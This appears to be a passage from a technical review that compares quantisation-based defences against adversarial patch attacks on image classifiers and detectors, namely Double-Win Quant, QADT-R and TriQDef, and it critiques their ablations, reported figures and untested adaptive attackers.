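
### Changing precision at random

Double-Win Quant (Fu et al., 2021) proposes using differences between precisions as a defence. During training, the software repeatedly switches the network between bit-widths so that one set of weights works at all of them. In use, it picks a bit-width at random for each prediction. An attacker can't know which one will be used, so the network often runs at a different precision from the one the attack was tuned to.

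This makes sense for faint perturbations, which transfer poorly between bit-widths. Patches transfer much better, and Double-Win Quant gave no visible protection against them in tests by Guesmi and colleagues. On CIFAR-10, LAVAN succeeded on 87.9% of images at 32 bits, 82.4% at 8 and 76.4% at 2, all within four points of the undefended rates given earlier. Guesmi and colleagues reported each bit-width separately and didn't reproduce the random switching, but that can hardly change the result, since the average success rate would be 80.7% with an equal chance of 32, 8, 5, 4 or 2 bits.

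The device must also be able to switch between precisions, which a chip that runs only INT8 cannot do. *2-in-1 Accelerator* (2021) proposes special hardware for switching precision at random.

### QADT-R and its noisy gradients

Guesmi and colleagues (2025) propose Quantization-Aware Defense Training with Randomization (QADT-R). QADT-R also varies the precision during training, but it trains the network on patches and does not need to switch precision at random during inference.

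The first part makes each training patch inside a quantised model. If Q_b rounds values to b bits, the training image is

x_adv = Q_b(x) ⊙ (1 − M) + Q_b(p) ⊙ M

where p is the patch. The network thus meets patches adapted to low precision, which ordinary patch training lacks. The second part draws new bit-widths for weights and activations at each step, from 32, 8, 5, 4 and 2.

The third part disturbs the gradient g used in training:

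g̃ = g + α · (β · g/‖g‖ + ε + γ · ξ)

Here ξ is random noise, ε is a tiny constant and the other Greek letters set the strengths. Guesmi and colleagues say this makes the gradients inconsistent between bit-widths, so that an attacker can't optimise a patch that works on all of them. The first term in the brackets can't do that, because it points in the same direction as g, and only the noise changes the gradient's direction. With their settings of α = 0.1 and β = 1, the first term lengthens a gradient of length 2 to 2.1.

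The noise also stops when training ends. An attacker who has the finished network can calculate its gradients without noise, so the third part can help only through its effect on the weights. That effect was small when the researchers removed one part at a time. At 2 bits on CIFAR-10, the attack's success rate rose from 31.3% to 33.2% without the noisy gradients, to 36.1% without the changing bit-widths and to 39.5% without the quantised patches. The researchers nevertheless describe the loss from removing the noise as the most pronounced.

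These ablation figures also conflict with the main results, where the attack success rate against the complete method falls from 28.5% at 32 bits to 19.3% at 2 bits instead of rising from 24.8% to 31.3%. The claim that clean accuracy drops by less than 2% holds for ImageNet, but on CIFAR-10 the 8-bit network lost 3.5 points, from 87.8% to 84.3%.

### TriQDef: one set of weights, several quantisers

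In 2026, Guesmi and colleagues took another approach with TriQDef, which trains networks at different precisions to process images differently. They had concluded that patches transfer between such networks because the networks process images in similar ways.

All versions share one set of weights. Each bit-width has its own quantiser, which sets the rounding steps. Training starts with high precision and adds 5, 4 and 2 bits later, because starting with very few bits makes it unstable. Half of the images in each batch carry a patch from a pool made at full precision. The loss is

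L_total = L_clean + λ_adv · L_adv + λ_F · L_F + λ_G · L_G

L_clean and L_adv are the ordinary classification losses on clean and patched images, averaged over the bit-widths in use. L_F penalises similar features and L_G penalises similar gradients. The weights λ_adv, λ_F and λ_G are 1, 0.8 and 0.5.

The feature penalty compares every pair of bit-widths i and j at several layers l:

L_F = Σ over l and i ≠ j of [α · Dice(E_i, E_j) + β · cos(H_i, H_j)]

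E is a map of the edges in a layer's output. Dice measures how much two such maps overlap and equals 2 · Σ(E_i · E_j) / (ΣE_i + ΣE_j). If each map marks ten pixels as edges and they share six, the Dice score is 12/20 = 0.6. H is the HOG list described earlier, and cos is cosine similarity. The gradient penalty L_G applies the same two measures to the gradients of the loss with respect to the image. Both penalties use only patched images.

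Since the camera runs only one of the versions, TriQDef adds no processing time per image. Training with TriQDef took 1.47 times as long as ordinary QAT on CIFAR-10 and 1.60 times as long on ImageNet. Patch training took 1.52 and 1.53 times as long, so TriQDef was slightly faster on CIFAR-10 but slower on ImageNet, although Guesmi and colleagues describe its training time as well below that of patch training.

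The next table compares the methods on CIFAR-10 with small ResNet classifiers. All figures except clean accuracy are success rates for LAVAN. "New" patches differ from the training patches in size, position or the precision used to make them.

| Training | Clean accuracy, 2-bit | 4-bit, familiar | 4-bit, new | 2-bit, familiar | 2-bit, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary QAT | 78.2 | 76.2 | – | 73.1 | – |
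| On patches | 75.5 | 43.2 | 67.8 | 39.7 | 65.3 |
| Double-Win Quant | – | 77.2 | 77.9 | 76.4 | 76.3 |
| QADT-R | 75.1 | 20.5 | 22.3 | 19.3 | 21.0 |
| TriQDef | 75.8 | 28.4 | 29.1 | 26.2 | 27.3 |

TriQDef did nearly as well against new patches as against familiar ones, and lost 2.4 points of clean accuracy at 2 bits. QADT-R did 6 to 8 points better than TriQDef against patches, but *TriQDef* does not include it in its comparisons.

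*TriQDef* reports robustness at 32, 5, 4 and 2 bits, but lists no results for 8 bits, the precision that matters most for embedded detectors. Its 5-bit LAVAN figures for patch training and Double-Win Quant exactly match the 2025 paper's 8-bit figures, so the 8-bit results are either missing or mislabelled.

### Which part does the work?

The ablation of TriQDef gives the following success rates on CIFAR-10 at 2 bits.

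| Version | Familiar patches | New patches |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 26.2 | 27.3 |
| Without the gradient penalty | 37.6 | 41.8 |
| Without the feature penalty | 55.9 | 55.9 |

On this evidence, the feature penalty matters most. But the row without it shows identical results for familiar and new patches at all four bit-widths, and also on ImageNet, which suggests a copying error. This version also did worse against familiar patches than plain patch training did (39.7%), which is odd because it still trains on patches.

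The ablation also lacks a version with neither penalty. That version would still train on patches at several precisions, much like QADT-R without its noise, and QADT-R's results suggest that this alone could be very effective. The benefit of making the networks dissimilar is therefore uncertain.

A table in the appendix of *TriQDef* suggests how Guesmi and colleagues count a success, which was another open question. The 32-bit network's accuracy is 85.2% on clean images and 54.86% on patched ones. The patch therefore fooled 35.6% (30.3/85.2) of the images that the network had classified correctly, which is exactly the success rate reported for new patches. The figures for the other three bit-widths match to within about 0.1 points. If the team always counted success this way, the earlier success rates at low precision need no correction for mistakes on clean images.

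The same table is poor evidence for anything else. It is labelled CIFAR-10, but its clean accuracies match those the paper gives elsewhere for ImageNet, so at least one label or set of figures is wrong. It also uses α = 1 and β = 0.5 as the standard setting, while the method section gives α = 0.5 and β = 1.

### An attacker with the deployed model

No published result tests QADT-R or TriQDef against an attacker who optimises a patch directly on the defended, quantised network. *TriQDef* describes a procedure that could produce such an attack, updating the patch at random positions and bit-widths by following gradients through the shared weights. Guesmi and colleagues say that training with these patches strengthens the network against adaptive attacks, but they do not label any of their results as a test of that claim.

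The closest test of whether TriQDef only hides gradients uses PatchAttack, a black-box method that adapts the patch without access to the network's weights. Its success rate against TriQDef on CIFAR-10 was 43.2% at 32 bits and 20.7% at 2 bits, compared with 61.2% and 49.7% against patch training. This is some evidence that TriQDef does more than hide gradients, but it isn't conclusive, because a direct attack with good gradients could still be much stronger. For QADT-R, the only reported attack on the defended network is LAVAN.

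If the test patches came from an undefended full-precision network, as those in TriQDef's training pool may have, gradient masking couldn't have affected the LAVAN results, because the attacker would never have used the defended network's gradients. But the results would then apply only to attackers who lack the deployed model.

TriQDef's two penalties are aimed at that attacker. They fall as the versions at different bit-widths differ more, whether or not any single version is robust. Both penalties could be low for an 8-bit and a 32-bit network that are each defenceless against their own patches but immune to each other's. Anyone with the 8-bit file could still fool the camera by optimising a patch on it, as in the nano-drone experiment. Only the patched images in L_adv train each version to resist attack.

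Sharing the weights also helps an attacker. Someone who obtains the full-precision version of a TriQDef network has the weights of every other version and lacks only the quantisers' settings, which a few calibration images might be enough to estimate.

Attacks designed for quantised networks may be stronger than the general ones used here. *Breaking TinyML* (Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues, 2026) reports that a two-step attack tailored to small quantised networks on microcontrollers outperforms earlier methods.

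### What a detector would need

The papers on QADT-R and TriQDef test only classifiers, not detectors, in both their main text and appendices. *TriQDef* includes PBCAT in one comparison, but on an ImageNet classifier. That comparison is also suspect, because the "robust accuracy" it gives for patch training (53.4% and 37.1%, higher is better) repeats the attack success rates from another table, where lower is better.

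To train a detector with TriQDef's loss, an engineer would first have to replace the classification loss with one for boxes and classes. Each image may contain several people, so it needs several patches, placed at random within the boxes as in PBCAT. The quantisers also need separate scales for coordinates and scores, or every score could round to zero.

The feature penalty could harm a detector more than a classifier. It compares edges across the whole feature map, and a detector uses a person's edges to place the box. If training forces the 8-bit version to represent those edges differently from the full-precision one, boxes may become less accurate even when the class is still correct. Restricting the penalty to the patch area might avoid this, but nobody seems to have tried it.

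The gradient penalty would require a lot of computation, because the optimiser has to differentiate the image gradient with respect to the weights. A 640 × 640 colour image has 400 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 image, and training requires a gradient for each bit-width. Five bit-widths form ten pairs, which with three layers means 30 feature comparisons and 10 gradient comparisons per batch. An owner who runs the detector only in INT8 could train with just 32 and 8 bits, which leaves one pair and four comparisons.

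That owner could also leave out both penalties and combine PBCAT with 8-bit QAT. The attack would then target the rounded network during training, using straight-through gradients, and the detector would learn to resist patches at the precision the camera uses. PBCAT's figures come from full-precision detectors, so it is unknown how much protection would remain at 8 bits.
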